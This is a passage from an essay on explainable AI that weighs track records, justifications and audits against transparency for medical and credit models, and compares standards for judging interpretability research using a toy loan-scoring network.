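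Testing and oversight may give people better grounds for trust than what happens in the consulting room. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) points out that people take paracetamol although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. If Americans believed that their drug regulator had no interest in patients' safety, its approval would mean little to them.

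Von Eschenbach similarly recommends ethics-based audits and wants the companies and institutions that control AI to earn people's trust. Outsiders can check some of the evidence that this trust is deserved, such as who paid for an audit and whether the regulator has ever rejected a product.

Babic and colleagues accept that institutions, too, may abuse trust or have better reputations than they deserve. In the Austrian credit case, trusting the authority that was supposed to enforce the first court's ruling would have been a mistake. The customer got further because she could take the dispute to another court, so a right of appeal may be a better reason for trust than an institution's reputation.

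### The case for a proven record

Reliabilists think that a good enough record can justify belief even if no one understands the process behind it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If today's cup is good because the machine is reliable, tomorrow's will probably be good too.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations. In their version, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

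- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own, because one expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic. They also require reasons to believe each source is reliable. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is not trustworthy if its random-number generator is faulty. They admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

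Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medical AI. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that staff are justified in believing its results if it is reliable. They think transparency only moves the problem, because the system is explained by a second program that produces a heatmap or a decision tree, and staff then need a reason to believe that program.

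The need to check explanations doesn't give track records an advantage over them, because researchers can test explanation methods too, as Adebayo and colleagues did by randomising a network's weights. If successful tests can justify believing a dose an AI recommends, they can also justify believing a heatmap.

Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) ask how the two statements fit together.

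The philosopher Alex John London makes the most persuasive case for trusting an AI on its track record by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). Meanwhile, treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

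London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. If a readable model missed 20 more cancers than an opaque one among 1,000 patients with the disease, many of those patients would surely prefer the opaque model.

Even when a system has a good record, people must still decide what to do with its results. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Durán and Jongsma describe one group of doctors who would give antibiotics at once and another who would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first. Ganapini's (2021) commentary, which shares the title *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* with their paper, distinguishes between believing an algorithm's result and treating it as a sufficient reason to act. Ganapini concludes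 that doctors may use algorithms to form beliefs, but that patients should trust doctors and not algorithms.

### When the record stops being a guide

Páez objects that data change after training, so a good record may not last. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a toxic factory that causes severe cancers in one postcode, where an AI learns to diagnose serious cancer whenever a scan is unclear. At first it is right to do so. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the AI may start to overestimate how serious the cancers are, and patients may have unnecessary surgery. Nobody can easily notice, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, it is hard to know whether it would ever have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the problem.

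*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes real failures of this kind. An AI that detected a diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but many images from a hospital in Thailand were unusable because of poor lighting. Several accurate models for detecting Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

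These cases weaken the comparison with aspirin. Grote notes that researchers often expect a drug's average effect in a well-designed trial to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas an AI's performance can drop at another hospital in the same city. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin keeps working the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

But the examples are mainly reasons to distrust records that are old or come from elsewhere. Nobody had to look inside the eye-disease model to discover that the images were too dark. A hospital could test an AI on its own patients and repeat the test regularly. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. An explanation can, however, give an earlier warning. A doctor who knew that the cancer model relied on postcodes could have questioned its diagnoses as soon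 as the factory closed.

A good overall record can also hide poor results for some patients. Suppose an AI is right for 99% of patients with a common form of a disease, who make up nine-tenths of the total, but for only 59% of those with a rare form. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.95$$

which says little to a patient with the rare form. Testing each group separately would help, provided that someone knows which groups to test.

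Grote also finds computational reliabilism too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma say a reliable system is more likely to give a trustworthy result next time than an unreliable one that was lucky. By that standard, a model slightly better than a very poor one might count as reliable. Durán and Jongsma would need to say how accurate and robust a medical AI has to be.

### Is an accurate medical AI better for patients?

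Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use it well. They argue that doctors may reject an opaque system even when it is better than they are. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. An opaque AI is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only half of cases, while they follow a readable AI that is right 90% of the time in nine cases out of ten. If they choose those cases without regard to whether the AI is right, the results are

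$$0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 80 = 87.5\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 80 = 89\%$$

The less accurate AI would then be better for patients.

The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm that seemed opaque. But in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, people followed a simple model whose workings they could see no more closely than a complex black box. Those people were not doctors, and doctors may respond differently.

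Hatherley and colleagues also argue that some doctors care less about accuracy than London assumes. In one interview study, a pathologist wanted the AI only to point out suspicious areas and said it didn't have to be very accurate. This shows that accuracy can matter less when a specialist will check the image anyway, but not that the pathologist needed to know why the AI had chosen an area.

They also argue that designers may have reason to build readable systems even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice, because a system can't help patients if doctors won't use it. That is sensible advice for a manufacturer, but training doctors to use the more accurate system might help patients more.

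The more serious worry is about what an AI values. Véliz and colleagues point out that if an opaque system recommends a course of chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can tell whether it has put a longer life ahead of less pain. The system may be very good at pursuing something the patient does not want.

Durán and Jongsma attribute the problem to a lack of choice rather than opacity, and suggest that systems should rank several treatments and list their risks and side effects. A ranking still depends on some measure of what is best. Developers can disclose which measure they trained the system to predict or improve, even if nobody understands the network. That would tell the patient whether "best" meant living longest, although it would not reveal every pattern the network had learned.

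### Can a justification replace an explanation?

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a reliable model that nobody can explain, as long as someone can justify its decisions. They distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, John fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood to get it tested. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it, because he put other people at risk when he could have gone to his doctor.

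They think LIME and SHAP are supposed to reveal something like a machine's motivating reasons but fail to do so, and that people should instead ask whether the decision was a good one. Similarly, an appeal judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not normally investigate what really motivated the trial judge.

Their main example is a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in a queue for kidneys. To justify his place, someone would have to consider how much Tom needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how other patients compare. That person might also hold that race must never count.

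In an extreme version, 50 older white patients in poor health occupy the first 50 places in the queue, and 50 young black patients in good health occupy the rest. People can see that something is probably wrong without inspecting the algorithm. Babic and colleagues consider whether a random procedure could justify even this outcome. But a fair lottery would produce it only about once in 10²⁹ draws, so the outcome is strong evidence that the queue was not random.

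Justification can also settle questions that no explanation would answer. For example, explaining how a hospital's AI predicted when a patient would die would not help anyone decide whether to tell the patient.

The proposal is weaker when the injustice lies in how the model decides. If race must never count, someone has to find out whether it did, and a good reason for Tom's place does not show that it didn't. A bank could justify refusing the applicant with a short history by showing that only about half of similar borrowers repaid, and that would be a good reason even if the model had refused because of race. Outcome statistics and tests with altered inputs can help detect the use of race, so a full explanation may be unnecessary, but the bank still needs some true information about why its model decides as it does.

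The comparison with appeals has a related flaw. A trial judge gives reasons before the appeal and has to stand by them, but an opaque network's decision comes without reasons, so someone must write them afterwards. A bank could find a respectable reason for refusing almost any applicant. Babic and colleagues recognise that people can give false justifications, but reply that requiring a justification gives others a claim to challenge. This helps only if the applicant can obtain the evidence for that claim.

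They also argue that understanding does not guarantee trust. A simple algorithm for allocating organs might be fair except that it reduces a patient's chances if they drive a red sports car. People who understood it would trust it less, and they would be right to. Without transparency, they might have gone on trusting an unfair system. Transparency can therefore reduce trust and still help people trust the right things.

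### Do people demand more of machines than of each other?

Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that requiring machines to be transparent sets a double standard. Hatherley and colleagues quote them as saying that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer cannot report what happened in their brain, yet customers accept an ordinary reason such as "your income is too low". It seems unfair to reject a more accurate machine because it cannot explain its decisions any better than the officer can.

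Von Eschenbach replies that the difference matters less when people judge the whole system of humans and machines. Most people will hear about the AI from experts, who can give reasons in familiar terms. Von Eschenbach also asks for much the same from an AI as from a doctor, which is the reasons for a decision rather than a complete account of the mechanism.

This avoids an unreasonable demand but leaves open what the experts need to know about the machine before they vouch for it. Grote reports a better reply from Günther and Kasirzadeh, who argue that technical systems malfunction because people make poor design choices, so people must be able to examine the technical details.

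Another reason to examine machines more closely is that people have long experience of how other people go wrong, but less of how machines do. A hospital manager might worry that a tired radiologist will miss a shadow on a lung, but would hardly think to ask whether the radiologist was diagnosing Covid-19 from the position of the patient's shoulders, as an AI might. Extra checks on the machine are a response to these unfamiliar mistakes, and need not hold it to a higher standard of reasoning.

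### Should AI make decisions that call for an explanation?

The philosopher Scott Robbins draws a more radical conclusion. As von Eschenbach and Babic and colleagues present the argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People need an explanation only when something morally important is at stake.
2. What needs explaining is the decision, not the person or machine that made it.
3. To judge the explanation, people must already know which considerations are acceptable.
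4. If they know that, they have no need for machine learning.

AI should therefore not make decisions that require an explanation. This would exclude it from loan decisions and from managing the queue for kidney transplants, but not from low-stakes uses such as recommending films.

Babic and colleagues reject the fourth step. A law school might agree that only college grades and an entrance test should count, but not know how to weight them to identify the best students. Machine learning could find the right weights. This example is a good defence of machine learning but supports black boxes less well, because a model with only two inputs could be simple enough for people to understand.

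Von Eschenbach accepts much of the argument but denies that it rules out AI for important decisions. If the AI is only one part of a trustworthy system, it is not the sole decision-maker, and other parts can explain the decision. Von Eschenbach agrees that it would be wrong to leave such decisions to an AI that remained completely opaque and unexplained.

This reply depends on whether the people in the system can disagree with the AI. A doctor who orders a biopsy before operating has separate evidence and can use it to explain the decision. A bank that automatically refuses every applicant who scores below 0.55 has no one who can disagree. Even if an employee approved every refusal, the AI would effectively be making the decision, and Robbins's objection would still apply.

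## How should interpretability be judged?

Robbins objects to letting AI make decisions that call for an explanation. Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021) summarises a 2020 paper in which the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that machine learning has no black-box problem and that interpretability should not be a requirement for AI.

Part of the complaint is that the word has no clear meaning. People call an AI interpretable if its users can understand it, but they rarely specify what the users should understand. It could be the prediction, the process inside the model that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. An explanation of what caused a network's output need not justify it. Krishnan compares this to a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. In the loan network, the applicant scored 0.5 because unit *u* stayed at 0,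 but that does not justify refusing a loan.

Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fair or reliable decisions, and may be able to get that another way. Kim and Doshi-Velez, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, list several alternatives, including tests of a system's performance before and after it goes on the market, and properties that its designers guarantee in advance. For example, a bank could build its model so that a longer credit history never lowers a score, and promise this to every applicant without having to explain individual decisions.

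Krishnan admits that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". The loan case shows where the argument works and fails.

### What an audit of outcomes can replace

An auditor who has the bank's decisions and repayment records, but no explanations, can answer some questions and not others:

| Question | Can the auditor answer it from outcomes? |
|---|---|
| Do the scores match how often borrowers repay? | Yes for people who got loans, but not for those the bank refused |
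| Does the bank refuse women more often than men with similar records? | Yes, if the auditor knows each applicant's sex |
| What in the model causes the difference? | No, someone has to test altered inputs or look inside |
| Did the bank use a wrong record for this applicant? | No |
| What would have changed this applicant's result? | No |

The last two questions matter most to the refused applicant. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly suggest that a system's builders may ask whether it complies with equality law, while the people it is used to assess may ask what they could do differently next time.

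Suppose the bank's files omit an old account for 50 of 10,000 applicants, and the bank wrongly refuses all 50. The overall refusal rate rises by only half a percentage point, which an auditor could easily overlook. For one of those 50 people, the missing account makes the difference between 0.5 and 0.9.

Even here, the bank could send every applicant a copy of their file instead of an explanation. That would be enough if the file had two entries, but an applicant with a hundred would need to know which ones had counted against them, so the bank would have to give reasons for that particular decision. Krishnan's argument is therefore much stronger for regulators than for refused applicants.

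Audits also depend on someone knowing what to look for. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify the problem they want a system to solve. They call this *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list every way a lender might treat someone unfairly.

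"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017) argues that systems that sort mail or prevent aircraft collisions need no explanation, because either mistakes have no serious consequences or people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solution in practice. A medical system does need explanation if its designers optimise it to control cholesterol without considering that patients may stop taking the treatment. It could pass every test of cholesterol control and still be a poor guide to treatment.

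Krishnan's argument seems limited to cases where people can define what they want, and so can usually test for it directly. In other cases, an explanation may reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, like the pneumonia model's low risk scores for patients with asthma.

### Tests with and without people

Someone who wants an explanation needs a way to tell a good one from a bad one. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how closely they resemble the real use of an explanation.

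In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users perform a real task with the system. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers should measure how well doctors do so with it. They should also compare its explanations with ones that people write. An explanation that doesn't help with the task fails, even if the doctors find it clear.

*Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In *forward simulation*, they use an explanation to predict the model's output for an input, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, they use it to work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

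*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose and measure a formal property that is supposed to make explanations better, such as using few features. A long list of weights would fail that test. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the property helps.

An explanation that passes a simple test can fail a more realistic one. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who saw a model with two weights were the best at predicting its output, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to study such gaps by filling in a large table, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Some rows could be loan cases in which a system has to help a lawyer deal with possible discrimination. However, each cell requires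 an experiment in a real application.

Researchers have mostly preferred less demanding tests. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, found that application-grounded evaluation was rare because it is time-consuming. Páez cites another survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations tested them on users.

The language-model survey also changes the meaning of "functionally-grounded". It uses the term for tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples are about simplicity. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, as with a short but false explanation or a printout of every weight.

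### Fitting the method to the purpose

Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme leaves open which task an explanation should be tested on. A means-end account of explainable AI starts from that choice. A designer has to settle what needs explaining, to whom, and why before choosing a method. The method is suitable if and only if it serves the end those answers define.

By this standard, how good a method is depends on who uses it and for what purpose. A counterfactual explanation suits an applicant who wants to contest a decision, because a layperson can follow it. It is less suitable for an applicant who wants advice, because it ignores how one change in a person's life affects others. LIME may be unsuitable for ordinary users even if it works perfectly, since someone who only uses an interface may not know how to interpret a local linear approximation.

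The account goes further than Zednik's, which matches questions to roles, because it allows for one person having several ends. The refused applicant might want to know why the bank refused the loan and also be curious about how neural networks work. Ends can also form chains. The bank explains a refusal so that the applicant understands it, and the applicant needs to understand it to contest it. The designer should start from the final end and work backwards.

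However, the rule does not by itself require an explanation to be true. If a bank's only goal is to increase customers' trust, the most suitable method could be a simple, reassuring text, even if it does not describe the model. To rule this out, the goal must include giving a true explanation. Only evidence can show whether a method serves its goal, so experiments like those Doshi-Velez and Kim describe are still needed.

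### Judging understanding by what people can do

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes judging explanations by whether they produce understanding, and understanding by what a person can do with it. Páez draws on the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that understanding something means being able to tell what would have happened if things had been different. Someone can also show that they understand a system by repairing it, improving it, making a profit from it or even gaming it. For example, a borrower who raises their score by asking for higher credit limits has understood something about the bank's model.

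Researchers can observe whether people meet this standard, so they don't have to guess what someone is thinking or rely on that person's own feeling of understanding. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that tested whether participants could identify the factor that determined a system's advice and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Compared with no explanation, rule-based explanations made participants better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice, and counterfactual explanations improved neither.

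Páez concludes that local methods are of limited use to anyone but developers. Feature scores show which features mattered to one decision, and a counterfactual shows how to change the output, but neither shows why those features mattered or why the output changes. People still lack a general picture from which to work out what the model would do in other cases. This is another reason Páez prefers short decision trees, in which people can also follow the branches that did not lead to the actual decision.

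The experiment by van der Waa and colleagues only partly supports this conclusion, since rules did not help people predict new advice either. One of Páez's main examples, a set of if-then rules for estimating stroke risk, also fits it awkwardly. The rules performed about as well as some more complex methods, but they predict strokes directly instead of imitating an opaque model. They therefore support Rudin's case for readable models at least as well as they support the use of surrogates.

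The choice of what-if questions affects whether a test exposes a mistaken belief. When the bank's approved applicants all happened to own homes, a person who believed the bank approved people for owning homes could predict every decision. To expose the mistake, a tester would have to ask about a homeowner with a short credit history.

Páez does not require understanding to be strictly true, partly because many claims about what would have happened are impossible to verify. That may be true of claims about the climate or the economy, but it is much less of a problem for a trained model, because anyone with access can run the altered case and see the score. The surrogate may be a simplification, but people's predictions about the model can still be right or wrong.

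### Standards for explanations of a model's internals

These tests mostly concern people who see a model from the outside, but researchers who look inside need a standard for claims about mechanisms. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition, for example by picking out the parts of an image that seemed important to a network, and that this had sometimes led to false conclusions. In 2026 researchers proposed several stricter standards.

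**Faithful first, then short.** Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, want explanations that break a model into parts and show how the parts produce the whole. It is not enough for an explanation to give the same outputs as the model. Someone should be able to rebuild each part from its description, at least approximately. Among the explanations that pass this test, they prefer the least complex. In simplified form, the aim is to find the explanation *E* that solves

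$$\min_E L(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(f,\hat f_E) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every part } f$$

*L*(*E*) is the length of the explanation, *f̂* is the part rebuilt from that explanation, *d* measures how much the rebuilt part differs from the real one, and ε is the largest difference the user will accept.

In the loan network, the explanation "*u* is 1 only when income is high and history is long" passes because anyone could rebuild *u* from it. "*u* is a mathematical function" is true but fails because nobody could rebuild *u* from it. "*u* detects a long history" fails because it is wrong about applicants with low incomes. A printout of the whole network is faithful, but any shorter description that is faithful enough is better.

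The choice of ε can decide what the explanation leaves out. We can treat the loan model as a single part and use the count of numbers in a formula as a rough measure of its length. The full formula has four numbers. Without the interaction between income and history, the best formula has three (0.125 + 0.45*i* + 0.25*h*) and is off by 0.075 on every score. If the user accepts errors of up to 0.1, the shorter formula is the better explanation by this measure, even though it would approve the refused applicant. If the limit is 0.05, the explanation has to include the interaction.

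Short descriptions are not always easy to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore distinguish the difficulty of describing a model's parts and connections from the difficulty of relating those parts to ideas people already have. A program can reduce the first, but the second depends on the reader. They suggest that the two will often decrease together, since a model that performs well may rely on the same regularities that people use to understand a task. This is a plausible conjecture. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, description length is a formal proxy for interpretability, and researchers still have to test it on people.

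**Rules for inferring a mechanism.** Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take a different approach. They don't score the finished explanation but set out what researchers may conclude from each kind of evidence. Researchers should always ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it. They should also treat their choice of what to study, such as single neurons or whole circuits, as a hypothesis that could be wrong. The remaining rules block particular jumps from evidence to conclusion, which the loan network can illustrate:

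| Evidence | Conclusion that does not follow | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read credit history from *v* | The network uses *v* | Change *v* and see whether the score changes |
| Switching off *u* lowers the approved applicant's score | *u* detects a long history | Switch off *u* for someone with a long history and a low income, whose score will stay at 0.3 |
| *u* detects both features together | *u* is the whole mechanism | Trace the other routes, including the 0.1 that history adds directly |
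| One trained network contains *u* | Every network that learns this task has such a unit | Train more networks from different random starts |

Neuroscientists have already learned some of these lessons. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings worse, which suggests that the region is essential for song. But its singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region had disrupted other parts of the brain that receive its signals. Similarly, in language models, later components can partly make up for one that researchers have switched off.

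**Findings that lead to action.** In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose beyond interpretability. They judge the work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well researchers have tested whether the action works. A paper that ends by suggesting its results "could inform safety research" does badly on both.

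They also want comparisons with simpler methods. On the AxBench benchmark, rewriting the prompt or training the model slightly more often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Outperforming other interpretability methods is therefore not enough to show that a method is worth the extra effort.

The computer scientist David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be useful. Orgad and colleagues largely agree. They cite a 2021 account of how language models store information, which recommended no particular action but which later researchers used to develop ways of editing the information stored in a model. They therefore propose tracking actionability without requiring it of every paper.

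Hu and colleagues' rules of inference and Orgad and colleagues' demand for action can lead to opposite verdicts on the same research. Aghzal and colleagues corrected most of their web agent's invented actions by steering it, a concrete and tested result, but they could not find the mechanism behind those actions. When they amplified one layer tenfold, the agent produced an invalid action, but it was a string of gibberish rather than the kind of plausible search box it normally invents. Under Hu and colleagues' rules, this shows that the layer matters but not what it does. Orgad and colleagues' standard is more favourable, though it would also require comparing steering with simpler fixes, such as a program that rejects any action not on the list of valid actions.

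### One letter, several verdicts

Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant a letter with a feature attribution. The attribution compares the applicant with those the bank approves, who score 0.9, and lists contributions of 0 from income and −0.4 from credit history. This gives the applicant's score of 0.5, which is below the required 0.55. The letter is correct, but whether it is a good explanation depends on the standard.

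| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proxy (few features, exact total) | Passes | Only one contribution is not zero, and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Forward simulation | Fails | A reader may think income is irrelevant and expect 0.9 for someone with a low income and a long history, who really scores 0.3 |
| Counterfactual simulation | Passes | A reader can tell that a longer history would have changed the decision |
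| Real task (finding a missing account) | Unknown | It points to the right part of the file, but only a trial could show whether applicants would look there |
| Means-end account | Depends on the end | It helps with contesting the decision, but not with getting a loan soon |
| Páez's what-if test | Mostly fails | It doesn't show how income and history combine |
| Gauderis and colleagues | Fails | Nobody could rebuild any part of the network from it |
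| Hu and colleagues | Passes if the bank is careful | It must state the comparison group and claim nothing about the network's internals |
| Orgad and colleagues | Partly passes | It would be more concrete if it told the applicant which records to check, and nobody has tested it |

The formal proxy is the least informative of these. A second letter that compared the applicant with people who have neither feature would list +0.3 for income and 0 for history. It would be as short and exact as the first, so it would get the same score, but it would give the applicant no reason to look for a missing account.

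Forward and counterfactual simulation give different results for the first letter, even though both are simplified tasks for people. The letter is adequate for the applicant, who needs to know about their own case, but it would badly mislead a journalist who used it to work out how the bank treats poorer customers.

A two-step decision tree would satisfy more of the standards. It would refuse anyone with a short history, then refuse anyone with a low income, and approve the rest. This tree matches all four of the bank's decisions and shows how the features combine, so it passes Páez's test, though a tree this short would almost certainly get some of a real credit model's decisions wrong. It would still fail Gauderis and colleagues' standard, because it describes the decisions and not the network. An engineer's account of *u* would pass that standard, but an applicant could do little with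 the activation of a unit.

Judging the letter only by the action it leads to would also be a mistake. Suppose the bank wrongly blamed the applicant's income, and the applicant, while looking for old payslips, happened to find the missing account and got the loan. The letter would have been useful even though it was false. Or suppose the history really was short and the applicant could do nothing about it. A letter saying so would lead to no action, but the applicant would at least know the real reason.

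Orgad and colleagues include faithfulness in their criteria for research that changes a model, but not in their criteria for explanations given to users, which are whether people do better at their task, whether they understand the explanation, and whether it stays stable. A refused applicant also needs a faithful explanation, even more than a developer does, because a developer who acts on a false explanation will often find out when the fix fails. The bank should therefore have to show that its letter describes the model accurately before anyone asks whether applicants find it useful.
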